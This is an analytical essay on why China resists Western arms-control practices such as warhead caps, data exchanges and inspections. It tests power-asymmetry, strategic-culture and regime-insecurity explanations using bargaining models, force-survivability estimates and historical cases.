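# Why China Resists Western Ideas of Nuclear Stability: Weakness, Strategic Culture or Regime Insecurity

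## What China accepts and rejects in Western nuclear stability ideas

States with nuclear weapons risk a war that starts because one side fears losing its weapons to a surprise attack, and an arms race that costs a great deal and leaves neither side safer. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked to limit both risks by signing treaties that capped their long-range weapons, exchanging data on their arsenals, and admitting each other's inspectors. The last such treaty, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. China, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, has never accepted a cap on its arsenal or opened it to inspectors.

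Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, while the United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile and Russia had about 4,400. Including retired warheads awaiting dismantling, their estimates are 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia.

Chinese officials and strategists accept much of the theory behind the old nuclear treaties, and they press one central point of it harder than Washington does. They object mainly to the treaties' published weapons numbers, negotiated caps and inspections.

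### The basic terms

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to engage in an arms race. The idea originated in the United States, but Chinese specialists use it too. Chinese arms control expert Li Bin gives almost the same two-part definition in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, but notes that other Chinese scholars use the phrase much more broadly.

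Crisis stability is the part of the definition that concerns striking first. The strategist Thomas Schelling wrote of "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and Wu (2025), in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, attributes US–Soviet arms control to that fear. It can arise even when neither side wants a war, if each believes the other may be about to start one. Missile silos illustrate the problem because they cannot move and satellites can find them. Kristensen and Korda warn that leaders who keep many of their most capable missiles in silos may feel pressure to launch early in a crisis, before an enemy can destroy them.

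Arms-race stability is about what each side builds in peacetime. Li's example is missile defence. An American first strike would destroy most of China's weapons, so the United States would need only a few interceptors to stop the rest. China can restore its ability to retaliate by building more missiles, which gives the United States a reason to build more interceptors.

Mutual vulnerability means that each side can retaliate with unacceptable damage after suffering an attack. In the early 1960s the US defense secretary Robert McNamara defined unacceptable damage as killing 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry, which American planners thought would take 200 one-megaton warheads. The American scholars Glaser and Fetter, who revisited these figures in 2016, point out that McNamara's threshold mostly reflected the point beyond which extra warheads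 destroyed little more, not what Soviet leaders could bear. Later estimates, which also counted deaths from fire, found that about 40 one-megaton weapons could kill a fifth of Americans.

In 2016 China had roughly 45 missiles that could reach American cities, with a destructive power equal to between 45 and 90 such weapons. That met the threshold on paper, but Glaser and Fetter judged that the United States could comfortably destroy half of the force before launch, which would have put China below it. China lacked a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that would survive an attack and get through defences in numbers sufficient to retaliate. Submarines are the standard example, because they are hard to find at sea. For decades China relied instead on first-strike uncertainty, a weaker form of deterrence that rests on the attacker's doubt that it can find and destroy every weapon. This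 is one reason China is secretive about how many weapons it has.

Damage limitation conflicts with these stability ideas. It means using missile defence and strikes on enemy forces to reduce the retaliation a state would suffer. Any protection one side gains this way weakens the other's second-strike capability.

No first use is a promise to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. If China were losing a conventional war over Taiwan, the promise would require it to accept defeat rather than use nuclear weapons. Beijing says the promise holds at all times and in all circumstances. The United States has never made a similar promise. The US Defense Department believes that China is now building the means to launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors detect incoming missiles but before any land. Such a launch would arguably still count as retaliation, but only if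 the warning were correct.

### Where China says yes and where it says no

China and the West agree on the broadest principle, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. China affirmed this with the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council in January 2022, and Xi Jinping repeated it with Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin at their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and announced no talks on reductions.

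The fullest official statement of the Chinese position is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office. It lists a fair amount of practical cooperation. China has a missile launch notification agreement with Russia, and in September 2024 it notified other countries before testing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and supports, in principle, an internationally verifiable ban on producing fissile material for weapons.

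Beijing does not object to all foreign inspections. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants. This shows that a secretive government can tolerate inspection, but it is limited evidence about nuclear arms control, because the convention binds every member to the same rules and inspectors at a chemical plant learn nothing about where China keeps its missiles. Supporting a fissile material ban has also required little of China so far, because Beijing makes its support conditional on an agreed work programme at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the participation of every key state.

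*The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) describes China as embracing transparency and risk reduction selectively, on its own terms. China's State Council Information Office holds that each country should decide for itself how much to disclose about its nuclear weapons, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present. Beijing accordingly publishes its doctrine but withholds its warhead count. It says the countries with the largest arsenals must first make "drastic and substantive" cuts, and that other nuclear states should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". It wants those first cuts to be verifiable and legally binding, so it accepts verification for American and Russian weapons.

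China has also proposed a treaty on mutual no first use. It sent a draft to the other four recognised nuclear powers in January 1994 and renewed the call in July 2024. American officials have reason to be wary, because inspectors cannot verify a promise about future use and the United States would give up more than China. Washington relies partly on the possibility of nuclear escalation to protect its allies in Asia. Still, the proposal suggests that Beijing is open to some forms of arms control, though it prefers limits on how states use nuclear weapons to limits on how many they own.

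Distrust underlies these positions. Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands*, reports that Chinese leaders see American calls for arms control as a way to constrain China's military modernisation.

### Washington's hesitation over mutual vulnerability

China's main request is that the United States acknowledge mutual vulnerability and build its forces accordingly. American governments have avoided a clear answer. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear policy review left the matter open, which upset Chinese experts. Glaser and Fetter quote one complaint that something must be wrong if the United States could not answer "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?"

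The American case for keeping a damage-limitation capability has some force. The capability might save lives if deterrence failed, strengthen Washington's hand in a crisis, and reassure allies such as Japan that the United States would run nuclear risks on their behalf. Some Americans also worry that a China with no fear of nuclear attack would be bolder with its conventional forces, an argument known as the stability–instability paradox. Glaser and Fetter disagree with the case for damage limitation. They argue that the benefits are small, because American and allied conventional forces can do most of the deterring, and that pursuing the capability would drive an arms race and give both sides reasons to act fast in a crisis. Specialists remain divided. In a collection on the question by Santoro, Williams and colleagues (2022), some contributors question the case for acknowledging vulnerability,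 while others ask what Washington could get in return.

Recent signals from Washington conflict. For years American officials told Beijing that their homeland missile defences were not directed at China. Then the Trump administration announced Golden Dome, a far larger system. Li's essay for Brookings cites a Chinese analyst's observation that Washington had for the first time openly aimed such defences at peer or near-peer rivals. In August 2026, though, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, conceded that neither country can absolutely dominate because both have nuclear weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026). The association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* suggested that a forthcoming strategy review might drop the damage-limitation requirement but add more options for limited nuclear strikes.

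Colby's remark comes close to what Chinese experts have asked for, but they have reason to discount it while Golden Dome goes ahead. Li complains that the Americans who attend nuclear dialogues tend to favour stability but cannot stop their government from building weapons that undermine it.

### What "convergence" and "parity" could mean

People who debate whether a stronger China will adopt Western practice often misunderstand one another, because both "stronger" and "adopt Western practice" can mean more than one thing.

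Chinese and Western concepts of nuclear stability have already converged a good deal. China refuses limits on its arsenal for now and names conditions for accepting them. It explains its doctrine and gives some launch notifications, but it does not disclose how many weapons it has or allow access to its nuclear sites. Wu observes that China's refusal of caps is easier to explain than its reluctance over milder steps, such as confidence-building and risk-reduction talks. Few people expect China to accept caps while its forces fall far short of the American and Russian ones, but the milder steps would leave its arsenal the same size.

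Parity is also hard to define, because it depends on what one counts. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) cites a Pentagon finding that China will probably match the United States in deployable warheads by the mid-2030s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calculates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile, although China could by then have as many intercontinental missiles as either country. Those 1,000 warheads would equal more than half of the 1,770 that the United States keeps deployed, but this comparison overstates China's position because China stores nearly all of its warheads away from their missiles. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) considers numerical parity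 out of reach and interprets the expansion as an effort to secure reliable retaliation.

China could match the United States in the ability to retaliate with far fewer warheads. Li calls the result "asymmetric strategic stability". It depends on American choices as much as Chinese ones, since better interceptors or better tracking of mobile missiles could undo it. Chinese planners may therefore not feel secure even when outside analysts judge that they are.

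Another form of parity is recognised status. Acton and Panda remark that arms control is perhaps the only field where Washington treats Russia as an equal, which gives Moscow a motive for taking part that has little to do with safety. China may not need arms control to gain such recognition. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*, that Xi used the Shenzhen meeting to show China's convening power while avoiding a three-way negotiation that Beijing considers unfair. If Beijing can gain equal status without accepting arms limits, the prospect of that status alone gives little reason to expect it to accept them.

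### Three explanations and their predictions

The power-asymmetry explanation is that China resists Western ideas of nuclear stability because it is weaker. Secrecy protects its small force, and caps on weapons would lock in its inferiority. As the gap closes, these reasons weaken and Chinese policy should change.

The strategic-culture explanation is that lasting, shared beliefs about force and security shape Chinese choices independently of the balance of power. Beijing attributes its arms control policy partly to a "cultural tradition of harmony", but a government's flattering account of its own motives is weak evidence.

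The regime-insecurity explanation is that the Communist Party's fear of losing power makes it secretive and distrustful of foreign intentions. More warheads would not remove that fear, because its source is largely domestic.

| Explanation | Concepts as the gap closes | Limits | Transparency | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power asymmetry | China comes to treat risk reduction as a shared interest | China negotiates caps once its retaliation looks safe | Secrecy protects less, so disclosure and inspections become acceptable | China is confident of its retaliation and still refuses limits and transparency |
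| Strategic culture | China uses the shared terms with its own meanings | China still prefers promises about use to caps on numbers | China explains its intentions and withholds its numbers | Policy shifts soon after the balance does, while beliefs stay the same |
| Regime insecurity | China may adopt the vocabulary, which costs the party little | China might accept caps that satellites can check | China refuses on-site inspection whatever the balance | China admits nuclear inspectors while the party feels under threat |

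China's response to on-site inspection of nuclear forces would best distinguish between the explanations. Accepting a treaty that satellites could verify would be consistent with either a China that had grown confident or one whose rulers still feared outsiders. Misperception complicates every row of the table. Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that widening perception gaps increasingly shape the US–China nuclear relationship, more than deliberate design does. China might therefore not believe it had reached parity in the ability to retaliate even if it had.

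The explanations can also be true together. Wu starts from China's weakness but does not expect strength alone to change its policy. Wu argues that decades of inferiority and foreign nuclear threats produced a tradition of putting capability ahead of reassuring rivals. Chinese strategists will have to unlearn that tradition, in Wu's view, and American restraint would help them do so. If Wu is right, China's strategic culture preserves habits that began in weakness.

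## Why a weaker nuclear power would refuse transparency and limits

The facts that prove a state is keeping an arms treaty can also help its rival attack it. An inspector who visits a missile base to count the missiles also learns where they are, what protects them and how quickly they could leave. A state with thousands of well-protected warheads can share this and still be able to retaliate, but a state with a few dozen may lose that ability. The power-asymmetry explanation is based on this difference, which would affect any weak nuclear power, whatever its culture or form of government.

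### The trade-off between monitoring and security

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals that can foresee where a race will leave them could save money by agreeing on that outcome. They rarely do, apparently because each fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) points out that a state could remove this fear by giving its rival enough access, and uses a bargaining model to work out why states don't do so.

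The model has two players, A and B. A worries that B will arm, and they are also bargaining over a dispute, such as territory. Each round has four steps.

1. A either takes costly action against B, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leads to war or an arms race.
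3. If B accepts, it chooses whether to spend C on a new military capability. The attempt succeeds with probability λ.
4. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. This probability is lower when A relies on its own satellites and spies, and higher when B admits inspectors or shares data.

Without an agreement, B stays closed and arms, because a stronger B can demand better offers. A either puts up with this or responds with war or an arms race. An agreement saves both sides these costs. Call the total saving S. B will keep a promise not to arm if

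δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − C

Here G is how much better off B would be if newly armed than if punished for cheating, and δ, a number below 1, discounts future gains. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is what B stands to lose, weighted by the chance of exposure. A always discovers a successful programme and catches a failed one with probability τ. Better monitoring means a higher τ, which raises the left-hand side, and cheating stops being worthwhile once τ reaches a minimum level, τ_min.

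If A's own satellites and spies reach that level, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to open up, which may show A where to strike or how weak B is. A must then prefer keeping the agreement to exploiting what it has learned. This requires

1 + δW(τ) − C + δ[λW_B + (1 − λ)V_B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is what A would get from a conflict with B when B's transparency is τ. W_B is what a newly armed B would get from a conflict, and V_B is what B could expect if its attempt to arm failed. The left-hand side adds what A could get by starting a conflict with a transparent B to what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. The right-hand side is everything the two can divide between them, now and in future. If the left-hand side is larger, no bargain can satisfy both.

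W(τ) grows as B becomes more open, so B can safely accept monitoring only up to a level τ_max. An agreement with inspections is possible only if τ_min, the least monitoring A needs, is no higher than τ_max. Suppose A needs an 80 per cent chance of catching B cheating, but B's secrets are safe only if that chance is at most 60 per cent. They will not reach a deal, even though both would gain from one.

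In this model, B stays closed because openness would leave it worse off in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their proofs. B is not hiding cheating, since A already expects it to arm. If openness did not weaken B militarily, B could always accept enough monitoring for a deal, however strong its temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman also show that the results hold when both sides can arm.

The model does not require B to be the weaker side, but weakness makes openness more dangerous. Revealing the positions of ten missiles matters little if B has 1,000, but a great deal if it has 20. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise expects monitoring to be harder to combine with security when forces are relatively small.

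A also needs less monitoring when the permitted force is larger. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because cheating would shift the balance less. If China's arsenal keeps growing, both obstacles to an agreement could shrink.

### Three historical tests

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three arms rivalries that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

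The first was between Iraq and the United States from 1990 to 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Washington was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The Iraqi office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without exposing how he was protected. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved this office, Saddam's palaces or similar sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The two sides never found inspection terms that both could accept, and the United States invaded.

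Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so countries could check on each other through spies and newspapers. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have told the difference. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused them because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and its safety depended on others not knowing. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how low the stocks were, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

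In the Cold War, talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks later succeeded because satellites could by then count missiles in fixed silos. Satellites could not track intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, so the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". Moscow refused, and Washington eventually decided that it could not accept them either. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators asked for access to a single production facility, where a sensor would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of the others. This approach produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

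All three outcomes fit the model. Officials who dislike a treaty can use the need for secrecy as an excuse, but some of the evidence comes from British cabinet papers and a 1951 CIA report, where officials had less reason to pretend. Scholars have no comparable Chinese archive.

The cases support the trade-off more than the idea that weakness causes it. Saddam mainly feared being overthrown, which fits regime insecurity at least as well as weakness. Britain was a great power hiding a temporary gap. The negotiators of the 1987 treaty succeeded by redesigning the inspections, while the balance of forces changed little. Strong states also refuse inspections that expose too much, though weakness lowers the amount of exposure a state will accept.

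### First-strike uncertainty

China's deterrent long relied on first-strike uncertainty. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) treats this as the probability, from zero to 100 per cent, that a state which strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation.

Even a weak force can create a good deal of doubt for an attacker. Suppose a state has 20 missiles, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average only one will survive. But the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the attacker runs a 64 per cent risk of retaliation. If better information raises the chance of destroying each missile to 99 per cent, the risk falls to 18 per cent. These figures assume that each missile's fate is independent of the others, but in practice a single informant or broken code could expose many missiles at once.

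Wu describes four ways to make retaliation certain instead. A state can build a very large number of weapons, keep at least one very quiet submarine at sea, keep silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or keep mobile missiles moving at random. China's mobile missiles did not meet the last standard because they stayed in underground facilities in peacetime, and crews would disperse them only on warning of an attack. They could also launch only from presurveyed sites, and the six service trucks in a launch unit for the medium-range DF-21 made the unit easier to spot.

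China depended heavily on hiding its weapons. Under their arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic forces and agreed not to conceal them in ways that would impede verification. If China had disclosed the same information, an attacker would have known where to aim. Chinese authors make this argument when they defend their country's secrecy.

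How much uncertainty is enough is a matter of judgement. The Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China in 1969, five years after China's first test, so a handful of early weapons had evidently not created enough doubt. Wu finds that Washington and Moscow began to believe China had some ability to retaliate only in the mid-1970s, after it had deployed the intermediate-range DF-3. Chinese leaders were not confident of this ability until the mid-1980s, when their missile forces could launch independently.

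### How much of China's force would survive

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled first strikes on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu assumed that China would send its mobile missiles to underground forward sites in a crisis, and gave the attacker several chances to detect them. Wu concluded that retaliation was far from assured and that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low.

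Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, cites a Chinese scholar's estimate that in 2010 China had a 38 per cent chance of successfully retaliating against the continental United States from its everyday alert level, and a 90 per cent chance at full alert. By that estimate, an American surprise attack had a 62 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, compared with 10 per cent once China had prepared. Such a wide gap gives an attacker a reason to strike before China can prepare. It also makes information about which missiles are ready or have left their garrisons at least as sensitive as the total number.

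Cunningham cites two other estimates. One found that 10 to 27 Chinese warheads would have survived an American strike in 2017 if China's forces were on low alert. The other, by two American scholars, found that China could probably deliver 10 to 20 warheads to the continental United States if it put its mobile missiles on alert early in a crisis. The estimates measure different things and rest on assumptions about American intelligence that outsiders cannot check, but all of them suggest that China's retaliatory force had little margin for further losses.

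China has since built hundreds of silos, but they may not help much. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, applied Wu's model to China's present force and to a projected force for 2035. It assumed that the United States would attack the silos with accurate submarine-launched warheads, and that half of China's missiles in 2035 would have warheads fitted in peacetime. On those assumptions, none of today's silos would be expected to survive, and no more than two or three silo-based missiles would be expected to survive in 2035.

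More mobile missiles survive a strike when they have time to disperse. CSIS calculates that if China's force were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 mobile launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads of 425 kilotons each. The area destroyed is usually assumed to grow with the two-thirds power of yield, so 30 of these warheads would destroy about as much area as 17 one-megaton weapons. That is less than half of the 40 that Glaser and Fetter cite as enough to kill a fifth of Americans, though it would still devastate many cities.

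The calculation leaves out several factors that would protect China. Chinese commanders could launch the silo missiles before American warheads arrived, although China has only three early-warning satellites. The United States would want to hold back perhaps half of its deployed warheads to deter Russia, and CSIS thinks the attack would use too many of the rest. Conventional cruise missiles could replace some of those warheads, but they could not reach the silo fields, which lie deep inland. The figures are therefore better evidence that a cautious Chinese planner might fear such an attack than that an American president could safely order one.

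Recent wars give that planner more reason to worry. According to Wu, the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without a confirmed hit on a launcher. But Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total, in its 2025 campaign. Israel had spent years infiltrating Iran's military and could fly over the country, an advantage CSIS doubts the United States would have against China.

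Better technology may narrow the difference. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses an argument by the scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that robotics and AI could let a country track an enemy's nuclear forces in real time. The paper stresses how hard this would be, because the attacker has to find and follow all of a country's mobile weapons at once. Even a small chance of missing one might deter an attack.

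### A worked example of disclosure and missile defence

A deliberately simple formula shows why disclosure threatens a small force more than a large one:

Survivors = N(1 − d·k)

N is the number of warheads that can reach the enemy, d is the share the attacker has located, and k is the chance of destroying a warhead once located. In this example, k is 0.9, and data exchanges and inspections raise d from 0.70 to 0.95. The defender then fires 44 interceptors, two at each warhead, and every pair succeeds, stopping 22 warheads. These values are illustrative and do not estimate what either country can do.

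| Warheads (N) | Share located (d) | Survive the strike | Arrive after interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 37 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.95 | about 15 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 370 | 348 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 145 | 123 |

Disclosure cuts the number of surviving weapons in each force by about 61 per cent. The large force can still destroy many cities, but the small one can no longer hit any.

Missile defence widens the difference because interceptors stop a fixed number of warheads, not a fixed share. Before disclosure, the 22 interceptions remove 59 per cent of the small force's survivors but only 6 per cent of the large force's.

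This is why Golden Dome could matter to China even if it falls far short of a complete shield. At two interceptors per warhead, it would take 30 interceptors to stop the small force's 15 surviving warheads after disclosure, and 290 to stop the large force's 145. CSIS expects China might have about 30 warheads left in the 2030s, which would take about 60 interceptors to stop. CSIS notes that advocates of better homeland defences already want to be able to stop an attack of that size. Beijing has denounced Golden Dome as an American attempt to gain "absolute security".

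Missile defences can cause trouble if leaders trust them, even though interceptors miss and attackers can use decoys. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2009), summarising a paper by Li Bin and Nie, reports their worry that American leaders would put unwarranted faith in missile defence and press China too hard. A prudent Chinese planner also has to assume that the interceptors will work.

The same arithmetic helps explain why a weak power would refuse limits. To get 15 warheads through again after disclosure, the small force would have to grow from 100 to about 255. A cap on warheads would prevent that. It would also keep the weaker side from compensating if its rival later built better sensors or more interceptors, unless the treaty limited those too.

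Both arguments are needed to explain China's refusals. Satellites can count silos, so China could accept a cap on them without admitting inspectors. This would involve little trade-off between monitoring and security, but it would still risk freezing a vulnerable force. Neither argument explains China's reluctance over hotlines, since they don't reveal missile positions or limit weapons. Weisiger suggests that the more Americans stress a hotline's importance, the more useful it becomes for China to show resolve by not answering.

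Matching the size of the American arsenal would not necessarily make China secure either. Suppose one state has 1,000 warheads, all in silos that its rival has located. If k is 0.9, 100 would survive a first strike, and if k is 0.99, only ten would. A second state with 100 warheads, 90 of them hidden at sea, would keep 91 if k is 0.9. If the power-asymmetry explanation is right, the second state should be more willing than the first to accept limits and inspections, even though it has a tenth as many warheads.

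Warhead totals are therefore a poor guide to when China's behaviour might change. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) cites a US Defense Department estimate that China's stockpile tripled between 2020 and 2024. But Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* calls comparisons of American and Chinese totals deceptive, because a very small number of deliverable weapons is enough to deter. An analysis in the online defence journal War on the Rocks similarly argues that three large nuclear powers could remain stable without matching one another's numbers if each kept enough survivable forces.

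Quieter submarines, better early warning and mobile missiles that disperse more often would be stronger signs. China has six missile submarines and keeps one on patrol at all times, but they are so noisy that CSIS expects them to shelter near the Chinese coast in a crisis, out of range of most of the United States. CSIS suggests that China may avoid arms control until it has reached both numerical parity and "qualitative parity".

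Washington may try to prevent that. Talmadge (2019) reports in *China and Nuclear Weapons* that China's efforts to make its weapons more survivable were already making Washington anxious.

### Whether beliefs also kept China's force vulnerable

For decades China made only modest efforts to protect its nuclear weapons from attack, though one would expect it to have worked hard at this if weakness drove its policy. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, Fravel and Medeiros (2010) describe how China accepted striking vulnerability even though it had enough fissile material for a larger arsenal.

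Poverty and backward technology explain much of why China's nuclear arsenal was small in the early years, but less of why it stayed small later. China's conventional missile force grew rapidly from the late 1990s, which Cunningham takes as a sign that China could have built many more nuclear missiles had it wanted to.

In a talk summarised in the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, Wu attributed the low survivability of China's nuclear force to a philosophy that emphasises the taboo against using nuclear weapons and puts political control ahead of survivability. China kept its warheads in a central depot away from the missiles, and required both the Politburo Standing Committee and the Central Military Commission to approve any alert or launch. These arrangements reduced the risk of an accident or unauthorised launch, but made it easier for an attacker to catch the force unprepared.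 Leaders who worried mainly about an American first strike would probably have chosen different arrangements.

Cunningham reports that in 2016 Chinese experts believed retaliation causing far less damage than the Cold War standard would deter the United States. They also saw little coercive value in America's remaining ability to limit damage. Beijing could therefore see a force as adequate even if Western analysts considered it dangerously weak.

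The timing of changes in Chinese policy also counts against a simple version of the power-asymmetry explanation. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, found that China's economic and military rise had not by itself changed its nuclear strategy. They saw more pressure for change from American missile defences and strike weapons that could threaten China's ability to retaliate. The explanation fits this finding better if weakness means having a nuclear force that might not survive an attack, rather than having less overall power.

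The objection better explains why China's force stayed small than why China kept it secret. A small force depends on concealment more than a large one does, so whatever persuaded China to stop at a few hundred warheads, revealing their locations would then have been dangerous. The belief that a few surviving weapons are enough can even strengthen the case for secrecy, because secrecy is a cheap way to help a few survive an attack.

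Chinese leaders' beliefs also affect when they would feel secure enough to accept limits or inspections. If they thought ten warheads reaching their targets would be sufficient, they might feel secure soon. If they wanted 100, they might have to wait for a new generation of submarines. Cunningham thinks China now wants a much more robust force and most likely aims to eliminate America's ability to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, which is a higher standard than Chinese experts used to apply. If that standard keeps rising as the arsenal grows, China could become far stronger without becoming more willing to accept limits or inspections.

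## Strategic culture and regime insecurity as rival explanations

Two governments with identical forces could disagree about how many warheads need to survive a first strike, or about whether to trust a rival's promise. The balance of forces cannot explain such a difference. Scholars have instead pointed to the beliefs about war that a country's officials share and to its rulers' fear of losing power.

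### From Snyder to Gray

In the 1970s American strategists were planning for limited nuclear war, in which each side would hit a few targets and spare the rest. This would only work if Soviet leaders showed the same restraint. Snyder (1977), in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a study for the American think tank RAND, argued that they might not, because Soviet history, institutions and politics had produced a way of thinking about nuclear war that conflicted with American ideas of restraint. Snyder cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs could slowly change, and that in a crisis the situation might matter more than doctrine.

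Colin Gray, another early theorist, used the idea more broadly. In *Strategic culture as context* (1999), he defines strategic culture as the lasting ideas, attitudes, habits of mind and preferred methods that a community passes on and that reflect its own history. He counts behaviour as part of culture too, because everyone who makes strategy grew up in some culture and cannot act independently of it.

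One of Gray's examples is Britain, which had long preferred to fight at sea but sent a mass army to the continent in the First World War. Gray thinks culture explains why this role felt so foreign to the British, and why some of them exaggerated their maritime tradition in the 1920s and 1930s, but not why Britain sent the army. Culture in this sense helps to interpret behaviour more than to predict it. It might help an American negotiator understand what an inspection means to a Chinese general, but not predict whether the general would accept one if China had nuclear parity.

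Gray applies the argument to Americans as well. During the Cold War, many American analysts believed they had found universal rules of strategic stability, and Gray attributes their confidence to American culture.

### The circularity objection

The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston objected that a theory like Gray's can never be proved wrong. For example, the claim that China hides its missiles because its culture prizes concealment is circular if the only evidence for that culture is the hiding itself. In *Caveat Emptor*, Johnston (2023) lists this and a tendency to stereotype among the faults of the first generation of research.

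Recent work can have the same problem. Bawa, Pandey and Kochhar (2024), in *Culture, Traditions, and Strategies*, describe China as having a dual strategic culture, which they link to the yin-yang idea of complementary opposites. They see this duality in China's calls for complete nuclear disarmament while it expands its own forces. But because the theory fits both disarmament and a build-up, it could not have predicted either.

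Gray admitted that early writers, Gray included, had at times been "perilously tautological", but still thought Johnston was making the mistake of a doctor who treats body and mind as entirely separate. Gray may be right about how people experience culture, but Johnston's narrower definition is more useful here. If every strategic act is cultural, no one can ask whether culture or weakness explains China's refusals, and we need to know that before we can say what parity would change.

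Culture changes slowly, and Gray advises scholars to find another word for anything that changes noticeably from one decade to the next. By that test, culture alone cannot explain the rapid recent growth of China's nuclear stockpile, which had stayed small for decades.

### Johnston's test on Ming China

Johnston defines strategic culture as a set of assumptions about force that officials take for granted and that lead them to rank some strategies above others. The assumptions concern how common conflict is in human affairs, how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and how well violence works. Johnston calls someone who rates all three very high a hyper-militarist, and someone who rates them very low a hyper-pacifist. Scholars can look for these assumptions in what officials read and write, then check separately whether the officials' actions match.

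Johnston (2020), in *Cultural Realism*, a book first published in 1995, applied this method to imperial China.

1. Johnston analysed the Seven Military Classics, a set of old texts, including Sunzi's *Art of War*, that later dynasties used to train officers. For each text Johnston worked out which actions it presents as leading to security, and so how it ranks attack, defence and accommodation. If the texts had disagreed, there would have been no shared culture to test.
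2. Johnston looked for the same ranking in memoranda about the Mongols that officials of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) sent to the emperor.
3. Johnston compared the ranking with what the Ming did as their strength relative to the Mongols rose and fell.

Johnston found two strategic cultures. One draws on Confucius and Mencius, praises virtue and treats force as a last resort, but officials used it mainly to justify their policies. The other guided their decisions. Johnston calls it parabellum, after the Latin maxim "if you want peace, prepare for war". In this view, conflict is constant, stakes are usually zero-sum and violence works, so attack ranks first, defence second and accommodation last. Under the principle of *quan bian*, or absolute flexibility, officials were to fit their strategy to the circumstances. The Ming tended to attack when strong, and to defend or accommodate when weak.

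Handbooks for generals are likely to favour force, so the memoranda are better evidence. The memoranda come from one dynasty with one main enemy, but Wang, in *Harmony and War*, also studied the Song dynasty (960–1279) and found leaders who prized military force and assessed their enemies' strength shrewdly. Scholars still disagree about the classics. Stevens (2026), in *Sunzi the Military Classics and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, sees a culture that is defensive in strategy but offensive in tactics.

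These studies undermine the official claim that China's traditions make it peaceful. Stevens notes that every leader from Deng Xiaoping to Xi Jinping has said that China will never seek hegemony. Ming officials also talked about virtue while recommending attacks.

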